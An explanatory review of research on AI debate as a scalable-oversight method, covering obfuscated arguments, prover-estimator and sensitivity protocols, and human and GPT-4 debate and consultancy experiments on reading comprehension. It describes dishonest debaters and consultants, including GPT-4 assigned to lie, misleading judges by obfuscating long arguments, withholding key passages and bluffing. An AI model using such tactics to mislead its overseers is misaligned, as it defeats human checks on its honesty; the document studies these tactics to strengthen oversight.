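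Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in a proof about a primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If so, the failure to find a mistake counts in favour of the proof, while the failure to find a factor counts for very little. A reader of their report also asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest proof. That seems a fair objection to this example, but it is weaker when the honest argument is also long.

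### The physics trees

It seemed to Barnes and Christiano that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of questions with the dishonest answers filled in, and the answers at one level should together imply the answer above them. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without looking over every node. A reader noticed that in the ball problem the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

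If judges distrusted every long argument in which everything has to be right, they would also distrust the honest arguments for these problems. The partial honest trees that the team published for comparison already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement between the debaters at any leaf was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. An honest tree for a problem called "Three bergs" had more than 20 nodes but had reached a leaf on only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined one particular node, because the debater hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes would be available to support it.

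Small doubts about each step add up in a long argument. If a conclusion needs 30 independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is 74% when each is 99% likely, and 29% when each is 96% likely. So a dishonest debater can concede that every step of an honest argument is probably right and still argue that the conclusion is probably wrong.

A judge can check every step they see, get every check right, and still be wrong about the whole argument. Paying closer attention wouldn't help, because those steps are correct. The judge has to decide whether there is a mistake in the steps nobody has examined, and the two debaters, who know the subject, contradict each other about this.

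The trees are good evidence that people can construct such arguments about real problems, but weaker evidence about how much harm the arguments do, because the team did not report how many debates honest debaters lost because of such arguments. Barnes and Christiano also found the tactic in free-form debates, but were less sure that it mattered there, since a dishonest debater who can write anything already has easier ways to confuse the judge.

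### Knowing the answer without having the steps

An expert can be sure a conclusion is false without being able to say what is wrong with the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano explain this by distinguishing two broad ways of knowing things. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or calculation. The other is to generalise from many examples, as when a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems quickly sees how to approach a new one. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, but the physicist's confidence may rest mostly on concepts that have worked before. An opponent can build an argument whose flaw those concepts don't help to find.

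The honest debater's own case suffers for the same reason. A physicist who reached the answer by a shortcut has to justify the shortcut to a layperson or lay out the long argument it replaced. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could establish with that confidence in a reasonable time using steps a layperson can verify.

One reader suggested that the honest debater should respond by debating whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. An expert may only be able to say that, after working on many physics problems, one approach feels messy and another feels clean. The expert may be right, but the judge can't check that feeling, and the opponent can claim the opposite.

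Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their complete arguments in advance, so that each can quote the other's and point to unsupported sentences. The team thought this was close to how people would run debates in practice, but that it would work only for arguments short enough to write down. That limit gives up most of what debate could do in theory when debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano think that with realistic computing power, debate can solve only problems in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who can also toss coins.

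They concluded that one can trust a large argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must be either small enough that a random search would find a single mistake, or robust enough that it fails only if it contains many mistakes.

### Is this peculiar to physics?

The logic example works in any subject where a debater can keep finding relevant claims whose truth neither side can guess better than chance. Whether debaters can usually find such claims is an empirical question, and the practical examples all came from one team and one kind of puzzle. A reader asked whether the team had shown the trees to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and the reply was "not systematically", so the honest debaters may just not have been good enough at physics. According to the same reply, such tests might also understate the danger, since people may not naturally be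 very good at this strategy even if machine-learning models could use it.

Barnes later wrote, in a comment on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the recipe might well fail for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, but she didn't expect a good honest argument to always exist. Her example, which she credits to Christiano, is a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing translations. It might know what a sentence means but have no compact argument that would show a person why it means that.

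This tactic is harder to use in debates about hidden stories, because a debater who has the text can look up many claims they would otherwise have to guess at. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that in 46% of the wrong verdicts in the NYU debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% the judge had ended the session prematurely. These most common mistakes were easier to correct than the failure in the physics debates, because a debater could have found a missed passage in the story, while the physics debaters searched for the false step and couldn't tell where it was. This is mild evidence that obfuscation is not a problem for stories of a few thousand words, but it is little evidence about subjects where an argument runs to hundreds of steps.

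Irving replied to Barnes in the same discussion that later experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem".

### Giving the doubt to the opponent

Theorists have looked for rules under which obfuscation wouldn't help a debater win. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers letting the honest debater test the opponent with a problem whose answer the honest debater already knows. In the factoring example, the honest debater multiplies two primes of their own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the opponent whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy confidently gives the wrong answer, the honest debater can prove it wrong, which discredits the opponent's claim to know such things. This requires the honest debater to make up solved problems that look just like the real one. For some problems, including certain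 puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, making up a solved example is as hard as solving one. The copy could also say that it doesn't know, and the post's discussion offers no worked-out rule for when to hold that against the opponent.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol in which the opponent does not have to find the mistake. The *prover*, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and the *estimator*, Bob, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that sub-claim. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last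 round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 steps and one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each step a 1-in-1,024 chance of being false. Alice has to point to a step where his estimate is wrong, but she can do little better than guess, so she will probably pick a true step. His estimate there is off by less than 0.1 percentage points, so she gains almost nothing. Alice therefore loses if she can't find a mistake in Bob's estimates, whereas under the earlier rules Bob lost if he couldn't find the false step.

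Brown-Cohen and Irving compare judging such an argument to reviewing a program written as one giant function. Both the reviewer and the programmer can be fairly sure that the program is full of bugs without being able to name one. An estimator can give such a program a low probability of working. A programmer who wants a higher estimate has to supply evidence, such as enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if any one test proves little.

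The same rule makes life hard for an honest Alice. If she gives a correct proof with 1,000 steps and Bob puts each step at 99.9%, the steps together have only a 37% chance of all being true. Bob is badly wrong about the conclusion but nearly right about each step, so Alice can't gain much by correcting him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims make little difference to the conclusion. More exactly, if each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

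$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. In a proof where every step must hold, one error is enough, and $\rho$ equals the number of steps.

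An unstable argument loses even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from obfuscated ones. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements. They suggest that a future system might handle mathematical proofs separately, with software that checks every step.

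Their guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so it gives reason to expect that training would reward honesty but can't settle a particular dispute. They prove that a good strategy for Bob exists and needs little more computation than Alice's, but the procedure in the proof can't be run because it needs the correct answers. Bob must also know what Alice knows. Irving accepted in the discussion that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against, and two human experts rarely know exactly the same things. The first version of the paper (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, June 2025) had an error in its main theorem that came from the definition of stability. Three further authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

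*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Bob may object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion. He doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. If Alice's answer is wrong, each run through $d$ levels catches her with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. An argument with three levels of 99 studies each, two-thirds of them in favour at every level, has 970,299 leaves, but a run has about a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a false claim. In the logic example, however, both halves of every split must be true, so $\rho$ is 2, and over ten levels the guaranteed chance is 1 in 1,024, the same as picking a leaf at random.

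Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about the claims comes from human verdicts on them. This supports what Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020. When the debaters don't know where the mistake is, the judge relies on spot checks, which work only if a false conclusion requires many false claims.

Barnes was impressed by the prover–estimator result but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that it doesn't solve her original examples. She had posed the problem as telling honest arguments of a certain kind from obfuscated ones, and the new protocol rejects both. The protocol helps if honest experts can usually find a stable argument, and Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that they can when there are enough independent pieces of evidence for the truth. The judge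 then needs some reason to believe that the evidence is independent, which they list as an open question.

No experiment with people since 2020 appears to have been designed to measure how often obfuscated arguments win, or how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. The debates that Carro and colleagues showed to lay judges in 2026 gave each side three turns of at most 100 words, too little for a tree of 30 nodes. Barnes would rather see experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply and have to reach the right answer very reliably than large, cheap experiments that test for an improvement on a baseline. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the 2025 discussion, suggested asking judges whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would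 have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

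## What the opposing debater adds

A debater who can search a story can more easily show that an opponent is wrong than the physics debaters could. The NYU group tried to measure how much this helps a judge. In its first two experiments, the debaters' arguments made no difference to judges' accuracy. In its third, judges did better with two opposing experts than with one.

### Two experiments in which arguments didn't help

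For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY. For each question, a writer argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters and attached one to three snippets from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The two sides wrote independently and did not reply to each other.

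The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds with the full story. For some questions they saw only the story, for others they also saw both sides' snippets, and for others they also saw both the snippets and the arguments. The researchers had picked wrong answers that fooled hurried readers, that careful readers found most tempting, or both, and they report accuracy separately for each kind of wrong answer.

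| What the judge saw | Fooled hurried readers | Tempted careful readers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and snippets | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

In every group, the snippets raised accuracy and adding the arguments lowered it, though not by enough to show that arguments do harm. In a pilot, giving judges 60 or 120 seconds instead of 90 made almost no difference. Judges who reported in a survey afterwards that they had read the snippets were more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no difference. Nearly a quarter of the 91 respondents had decided to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them.

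One possible reason was that nobody had answered the misleading arguments. So Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round in which new writers attacked the existing arguments. They tried out 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them five minutes for each judgement. These judges picked the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and the snippets, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the counter-arguments too. Otherwise they were wrong or abstained. The differences weren't statistically significant. When the researchers made abstaining more profitable, judges chose the wrong answer 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without.

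Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this. In a sample that the researchers read closely, 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the other side. The readers noticed that a debater defending a plainly false answer was at a strong disadvantage. When the question called for interpretation, for example of a story's mood, the two sides looked more evenly matched, and several readers thought such questions might be debatable.

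Both experiments tested what arguments add to evidence, because judges in the comparison condition already had snippets from both sides. An opponent may help mainly by finding passages that the other side would rather leave out. If so, judges in both conditions had that help, and comparing them couldn't show its effect.

The judges could also consult the story themselves. In one debate about an alien ship's main concern, a writer claimed that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No snippet can prove an absence, but a judge can search the text for a mention instead of relying on the other side to find one if there is one.

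### One expert or two

In the 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. They designed consultancy as a worst case of training a model on human ratings. In both conditions, experts could include quotes that software verified as verbatim from the story, and the judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotes. A consultant had twice as much room, so both conditions had the same total limit per round.

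Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. These percentages are consistent with 130 and 71 correct verdicts, which give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 78% to 89% for debate and 64% to 82% for consultancy. The interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. The reported p-value is 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. With one more wrong verdict in the debates, the p-value would have been about 0.06.

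The debate and consultancy sessions differed in more than the number of experts. The debates ran from February to August 2023, but the group only developed consultancy in June, and the pool of participants changed over those months. When regular feedback sessions began, participants already had plenty of practice with debate but were still getting used to consultancy, which may have favoured debate. Some sessions shared a story or a question, so they weren't fully independent. After adjusting for differences between judges, Michael and colleagues still found a difference between debate and consultancy, but it was barely significant (p = 0.0487).

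I would hesitate to rely on this result alone, but a later study with a better-balanced design found a gap of the same size.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the experts and people as the judges. In the ICML conference version, judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, though the team's forum post gives 76% for consultancy. The same 21 judges worked on the same 47 questions in both conditions over the same four weeks, so changes in the participants can't explain the gap.

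In consultancy, judges err mostly when the consultant is dishonest. At NYU, dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges sided with honest ones about 88% of the time, which is about as accurate as judges were in debate. The benefit of an opponent therefore depends on how often experts lie. If nine in ten consultants were honest and judges behaved the same way, judges would be right about 85% of the time without an opponent.

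Judges of consultancies also put too much confidence in their verdicts. Each judge received a score of

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50–50 scores −1, while one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.3 before the deduction for extra rounds. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. By this measure, judges would have done better to guess at the start than to question a consultant.

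### Passages that a consultant leaves out

Two sessions on the same question show what a judge can miss. Michael and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they aren't typical. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story *The Cool War*, sells ammunition to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

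In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer by quoting Pashkov's remark to the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge suspected something was missing and asked what evidence the other side would use. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans are later arrested, but called the case for the other answer a tough sell. The judge then asked for the first 500 characters of the story, the last 500, and something about Pashkov's thoughts. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, noting that the consultant might still be hiding evidence.

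In the debate, the dishonest debater used the same remark, and after the opening statements the judge put 70% on the wrong answer. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, which he has taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and another in which an official reports finding it. After three rounds, the judge put 99% on the correct answer. The judge in the consultancy had asked sensible questions but, unlike the honest debater, had to guess where in the story to look.

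In 52% of the wrong verdicts in NYU's consultancies (13 of 25, inferred from the reported percentages), the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of their consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. They note that when a judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, the judge can't tell an honest consultant who has none from a dishonest one who is hiding it.

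The NYU judges learned to ask for text from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't covered, sometimes at random. They also described how the other answer might be true, so that the consultant would have to look for evidence against it. Dishonest consultants learned to say that the story contained no evidence for the other side, or to act cooperative when the judge grew suspicious. Random requests, like spot checks on a long argument, will usually miss a single decisive passage, and the average consultancy revealed only 5.8% of the story.

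An opponent solves this problem only by finding the missing passage and using it well. In the 24 NYU debates that judges got wrong, the most common fault was the honest debater's poor use of evidence, and in 21% the honest debater didn't reply directly to the other side. In Khan and colleagues' debates between language models, the honest debater chose poor quotes in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong and didn't respond adequately to the opponent in 26%. Judges can also miss a good reply, and in 38% of the NYU debates they got wrong, they missed a clear argument from the honest debater. The researchers assigned these overlapping categories by hand, knowing the right answer.

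### Trusting claims that the opponent doesn't dispute

An opponent can also help a judge without quoting anything. If an opponent who has read the story and wants to win doesn't dispute a claim, the judge has some reason to believe it. A consultant has no opponent, so they have to support more claims with quotes.

Michael and colleagues offer this to explain a difference in how the experts wrote. Two debaters together quoted 362 characters of new text per round, while a single consultant quoted 402, even though the debaters wrote more overall (1,319 characters against 1,004). Quotes therefore made up about 27% of the text in debates and 40% in consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

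The numbers fit the explanation but don't establish it, because judges of consultancies had learned to demand as many quotes as the limit allowed, and debaters needed some of their space to answer each other. The study didn't measure how much more a judge believes a claim after the opponent leaves it unchallenged, which would test the explanation directly.

In the debate about Pashkov, one reason the judge gave for the verdict was that the dishonest debater hadn't contested the evidence. But the judge had asked for a long passage from the story, and that debater spent the last turn quoting as much of it as the limit allowed, which left little room for a rebuttal. The judge reached the right answer, and the quotes about the invoice supported it, but the lack of a rebuttal was weaker evidence than the judge thought.

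### Why the results changed between 2022 and 2023

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates helped judges when the earlier ones hadn't. The earlier judges could open the story, and may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments. The earlier debates ended after one or two turns, so the writers didn't have to defend what they had said. A debater who may face another round has more reason to avoid claims the opponent can expose. Finally, the judges in 2023 could ask the debaters questions.

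The 2023 experiment introduced all of these changes together. It also replaced freelance writers with people who were mostly experienced in competitive debating, including 12 members of the university's debate team. Its results therefore can't show which change mattered. In an early pilot, the group found that debates in which the judge couldn't intervene were more confusing and often ended too early, because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. The group didn't measure the effect on accuracy.

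Khan and colleagues found that human judges were just as accurate when they read a finished debate as when they could question the debaters after each round. The debaters were language models and the number of rounds was fixed, so questions may still matter in debates between people. But the result makes questions a less likely explanation for the change.

The evidence about the length of debates comes from language models acting as judges. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds didn't make these judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise reports equal accuracy after one and two turns. It also compares two kinds of one-turn session that look identical to the judge, who reads one argument for each answer and no replies. The models in one kind had trained to win debates, and those in the other had trained as consultants.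 Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training, but later in training they were more accurate with the models trained to debate.

So competing against an opponent can improve what a debater writes even if the opponent never gets to reply. The one-turn models faced no replies in training either, so they can't have learned to avoid claims that a reply would expose. They may have learned to write arguments that hold up when the judge reads them beside the other side's case. But the writers in 2022 also competed for the judge's choice, and their arguments didn't help, so competition alone doesn't explain the later success.

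None of these studies tested the remaining explanation by giving the same debates to judges with and without access to the story. This gap seems important because judges who can look up the answer have less need of either debater, so an experiment that gives them the story could miss a benefit that appears when they can't read it.

The studies also made different comparisons. The 2022 study tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotes from both sides, while the 2023 study tested whether two experts are better than one. Both results could be right if the second expert helps mainly by providing quotes rather than arguments. The NYU group could have tested this by showing some judges only the quotes from its debates. Khan and colleagues tried something similar with a language model as judge, and it was more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue.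 If people respond the same way, the opponent helps mainly by providing evidence rather than rebuttal.

### What an unanswered claim proves

The value of an opponent's silence depends on how likely the opponent was to expose a false claim. Suppose a judge initially thinks that a claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is false, the opponent will expose it with probability $r$, and if it is true, the opponent will leave it alone. After the opponent says nothing,

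$$\Pr[\text{the claim is true}] = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If a claim has a 50% chance of being true and an opponent who catches nine false claims in ten doesn't object to it, the probability that it is true rises to 91%. With an opponent who catches half of false claims, it rises to 67%. If the opponent can't find the flaw at all, as with the long arguments in the physics debates, it stays at 50%.

An opponent who finds a flaw also needs a turn to reply and enough space to show what is wrong. In 25% of the debates that NYU's judges got wrong, the judge stopped after the opening statements. The debaters write these at the same time without seeing each other's, so neither could challenge the other's claims, and $r$ was zero for every claim. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, before anyone could answer the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at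 least one more round in both situations.

Judges in the debates were also overconfident when they felt nearly certain. When they gave an answer at least a 95% probability, they were right 88% of the time. This could be partly because they trusted undisputed claims too much, but misleading quotes or inattention could also have contributed.

When $r$ is high, a judge can learn something from an unanswered claim that no quote could show. In the invented story about the vet Hollis, no passage proves that he never sells one of the missing calves. But if he did sell one, a single passage could refute the claim, and the opponent would have a strong reason to find it. A judge who hears no objection can therefore be fairly confident in a claim about the whole story after reading almost none of it. The judge can be right this way without understanding the story, and it requires less of them than checking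 a quote.

An opposing debater helps the judge less with claims about what the facts mean. The dishonest debater can admit that Hollis refused the heifer and say that a careful swindler would have done the same. No passage directly contradicts this, so the debater can keep saying it and never falls silent, which would have settled the matter for the judge. The judge then learns little from the objection, because the debater would have made it whether or not the claim was true.

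The rules on lying affect how much a debater risks by making a false claim. The NYU group chose not to punish every lie because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and judges can't always tell when someone has lied. It asked judges to estimate which answer the question's author had marked as correct, taking into account debaters' behavior and skill.

Judges still usually turned strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, which occasionally led them to the wrong answer. Some dishonest debaters convinced the judge that the honest one had lied, and some honest debaters had misread the story. At least one honest debater lied deliberately because it seemed the best way to win. An exposed falsehood from the honest side contributed to two of the 24 debates that judges got wrong. Leniency protects honest debaters who make such mistakes but also makes bluffing less risky,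 so an unchallenged claim deserves somewhat less trust. Michael and colleagues expect strict punishment to become more useful as debaters make fewer mistakes.

They also describe a more cautious policy, in which judges decide a debate only when one side has given positive proof and otherwise report that they are unsure. This protects judges from trusting a claim just because the opponent couldn't find its flaw. But judges who demand proof of everything learn nothing from an opponent's failure to object, and they can reach only conclusions whose proof fits into the debate.

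## Cues in the debaters' behaviour and style

The NYU judges were allowed to consider debaters' behaviour, so they could follow their instructions and still base a decision on a cue. The researchers tried to remove some cues in advance, but their transcripts show judges using others.

### Delays, names and emojis

Irving and Askell had warned that inventing a lie takes extra time, and Michael and colleagues saw that the dishonest debater often did need longer to write a speech. Participants logged in when they could, and a debate might stretch over days, so judges could have learned to side with whoever answered first. To prevent this, the software showed the judge neither speech until both debaters had submitted. In a consultancy there is no second speech to wait for, so the judge might still have noticed a long delay.

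The software hid participants' names until they had filled in a feedback form, which asked them to guess who the others were. Only 19 people took part, 12 of them from one debate team, so some judges may have recognised a teammate's writing and known how that teammate writes when defending a bad answer.

These precautions can't hide what the debaters write. One debate, picked at random for publication, was about an alien people called the Uxen. After the opening statements, the judge gave the correct answer a 75% probability. The honest debater then added one short quote, and the dishonest debater wrote only, "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy". The judge complained that the debate had taken too long and that the emojis were annoying, and raised the probability to 99%. A debater who gives up like this is probably defending the wrong answer, but the message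 contains no information about the Uxen, and a debater determined to win wouldn't send it.

### When GPT-4 has to lie

The NYU group also ran sessions in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, played the experts and people judged. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so adding a second GPT-4 to argue the other side made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Neither figure differs significantly from the corresponding result with human experts, which was 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy.

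The similar totals hide a large difference in when judges went wrong.

| Consultant | Judges right when the consultant was honest | Judges right when the consultant was dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| A person | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% |

Human consultants got away with lying more often than GPT-4 did. Judges reached the correct verdict 60% of the time when a human consultant lied and 87% of the time when GPT-4 lied. This difference is fairly solid, since chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. It's less certain that judges did better with a lying GPT-4 than with an honest one. The percentages fit 33 correct verdicts out of 38 when GPT-4 lied and 28 out of 38 when it was honest, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in seven.

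Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, or gets it to make a good case for the other answer, can be fairly sure it is defending the wrong one. When GPT-4 is honest, the judge gets no such signal and is left wondering whether they missed a lie.

In feedback sessions, participants shared ways of getting GPT-4 to reveal that it was defending the wrong answer. Judges could ask it about the other answer, or ask for a summary of the whole story, which might reveal the right one. Participants also advised judges to distrust arguments with very few quotes, or with quotes unrelated to the claims around them, because the model was bad at making the evidence seem to support a wrong answer. A shortage of quotes only suggests which answer the model has to defend, whereas a summary that reveals the plot gives the judge evidence about the story.

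Judges differed in skill much more in the GPT-4 consultancies than in the other settings, according to the group's statistical model. This could be because some judges had learned these tricks and others hadn't, but the study didn't test that.

GPT-4 was a poor debater in other ways too. In its debates, the two sides together quoted 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for humans. Judges picked the right side about four times in five, but they averaged −1.20 in debates and −1.16 in consultancies under NYU's scoring rule because their confidence was poorly calibrated and the sessions were long. Both averages were worse than the −1 they would have scored by guessing at the start.

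GPT-4 also debated why the spy Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans. Before reading anything, the judge put 60% on the correct answer, that Pashkov wants scapegoats, because it seemed "more like a government tactic". Both debaters then repeated the same few quotes for seven rounds. The judge called the debate circular and stopped at 65%. The verdict counts as correct, although the debate moved the judge by only five percentage points.

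In the consultancy on the same question, GPT-4 was honest. The judge stayed at 50% for two rounds and then jumped to 99% without giving a reason. The reply just before the jump was about Pashkov's plan to bring a writer to Stockholm. It quoted nothing about the Cubans, and the consultant never quoted the passages about the invoice that had settled the question in the debate between people. Two illustrative sessions can't show how often this happens, but they show that a judge can be right without seeing a good reason.

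### What the answer options give away

Khan and colleagues asked people to choose between the two answers without the story, quotes or an expert. The participants were right 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so something in the questions or answers must have helped them. A language model in the same position was right 48% of the time.

A judge in one NYU consultancy drew on a cue in the answer options before the consultant had written anything. The question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body doctors adapt to life on another planet. One option was superhuman powers, and the other was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences. The judge explained that the first seemed more likely in general, but that the second seemed too clever for the question's author to have invented as a wrong answer. The judge put 55% on the second, which was correct.

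Michael and colleagues told all the NYU participants how the questions had been written, because some questions contained mistakes and judges were supposed to predict the question writer's answer even then. Debaters who had read the story rated the answer marked correct as disputable or worse about 13% of the time. In one debate about two doctors' specialities, both options were wrong, because the story says they were medicine and surgery. The debater defending "Blood, Brain" admitted this and argued about what the question writer might have been thinking. The judge chose "Unknown" more or less by default, with 60% confidence, and the researchers counted the verdict as correct, although a judge who understood the story perfectly would have rejected both options.

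These cues probably account for only a small part of the judges' success. Suppose the options reveal the answer to one question in five and judges guess on the rest. Judges would then be right 60% of the time, the figure Khan and colleagues report. To reach the 88% that judges achieved in debates, they would have to get 85% of the remaining questions right.

In 91% of the NYU debates, judges gave a starting probability between 45% and 55%, so they rarely claimed to have a hunch. But because only their final probability counted towards their score, a judge with a slight leaning lost nothing by writing 50% at the start.

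### Misreading a debate

Among the overlapping faults that the NYU researchers recorded in sessions with wrong verdicts, these concern how the judge read the debate or consultancy:

| What went wrong | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
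| The judge gave too much weight to the honest side's style | 13% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style won the judge over | 8% | 8% |

The categories in the last two rows are the closest to cues. In the debates, they account for three and two sessions out of 24, while nine judges missed a clear argument. So superficial behaviour misled judges less often than inattention did.

This is weak evidence that judges seldom used cues, because the researchers only classified wrong verdicts, and a usually reliable cue would mostly produce correct ones. If a judge watched for stalling, and the staller was usually the liar, the table would include only the few sessions where the cue misled the judge. The feedback form asked all participants how sound the judge's reasoning had been, and asked debaters whether the judge had decided for the right reasons. Their answers for the 130 correct debates would be better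 evidence about cues than the list of errors.

Judges also differed in accuracy. Two judges who co-wrote the study were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, while the others were right about 80% of the time. If the two split the debates equally, a judge of average accuracy would get all 18 right only about 4% of the time, so luck doesn't explain both records very well.

They may simply have been more careful and patient than the judges behind many of the wrong verdicts. But they also knew unusually well how the questions had been made and how the participants argued. Their record shows that near-perfect judging was possible in this experiment, but not that an equally careful judge without that knowledge could have done it.

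Khan and colleagues used judges who had less opportunity to learn cues. They recruited 30 people through an annotation platform and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. After the initial training, nobody told these judges whether their verdicts were right, whereas the NYU judges learned the correct answer after every session and could use it to work out what liars tend to do. Khan and colleagues' judges still reached 88% accuracy with debates. This is some evidence that debate doesn't depend on judges learning the debaters' habits, although they could have started with everyday ideas about evasiveness.

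### Debaters selected for winning

If judges are right because liars give themselves away, their accuracy should fall when debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues tested this with language models. For each turn, a model wrote several arguments, up to 32. Another model, which had no access to the story or the right answer, picked the one a judge would probably find most persuasive. Some debaters also revised their arguments in response to criticism.

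The researchers entered 20 such debaters in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and calculated Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers, $E^C$, and another for defending wrong ones, $E^I$. If two copies of the same model debate, these ratings predict that

$$\Pr[\text{the honest side wins}] = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I - E^C)/400}}.$$

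A model whose rating is 200 points higher when it defends correct answers than when it defends wrong ones should win about 76% of debates against a copy of itself defending the wrong answer. This advantage tended to be larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. Khan and colleagues then had each model debate a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

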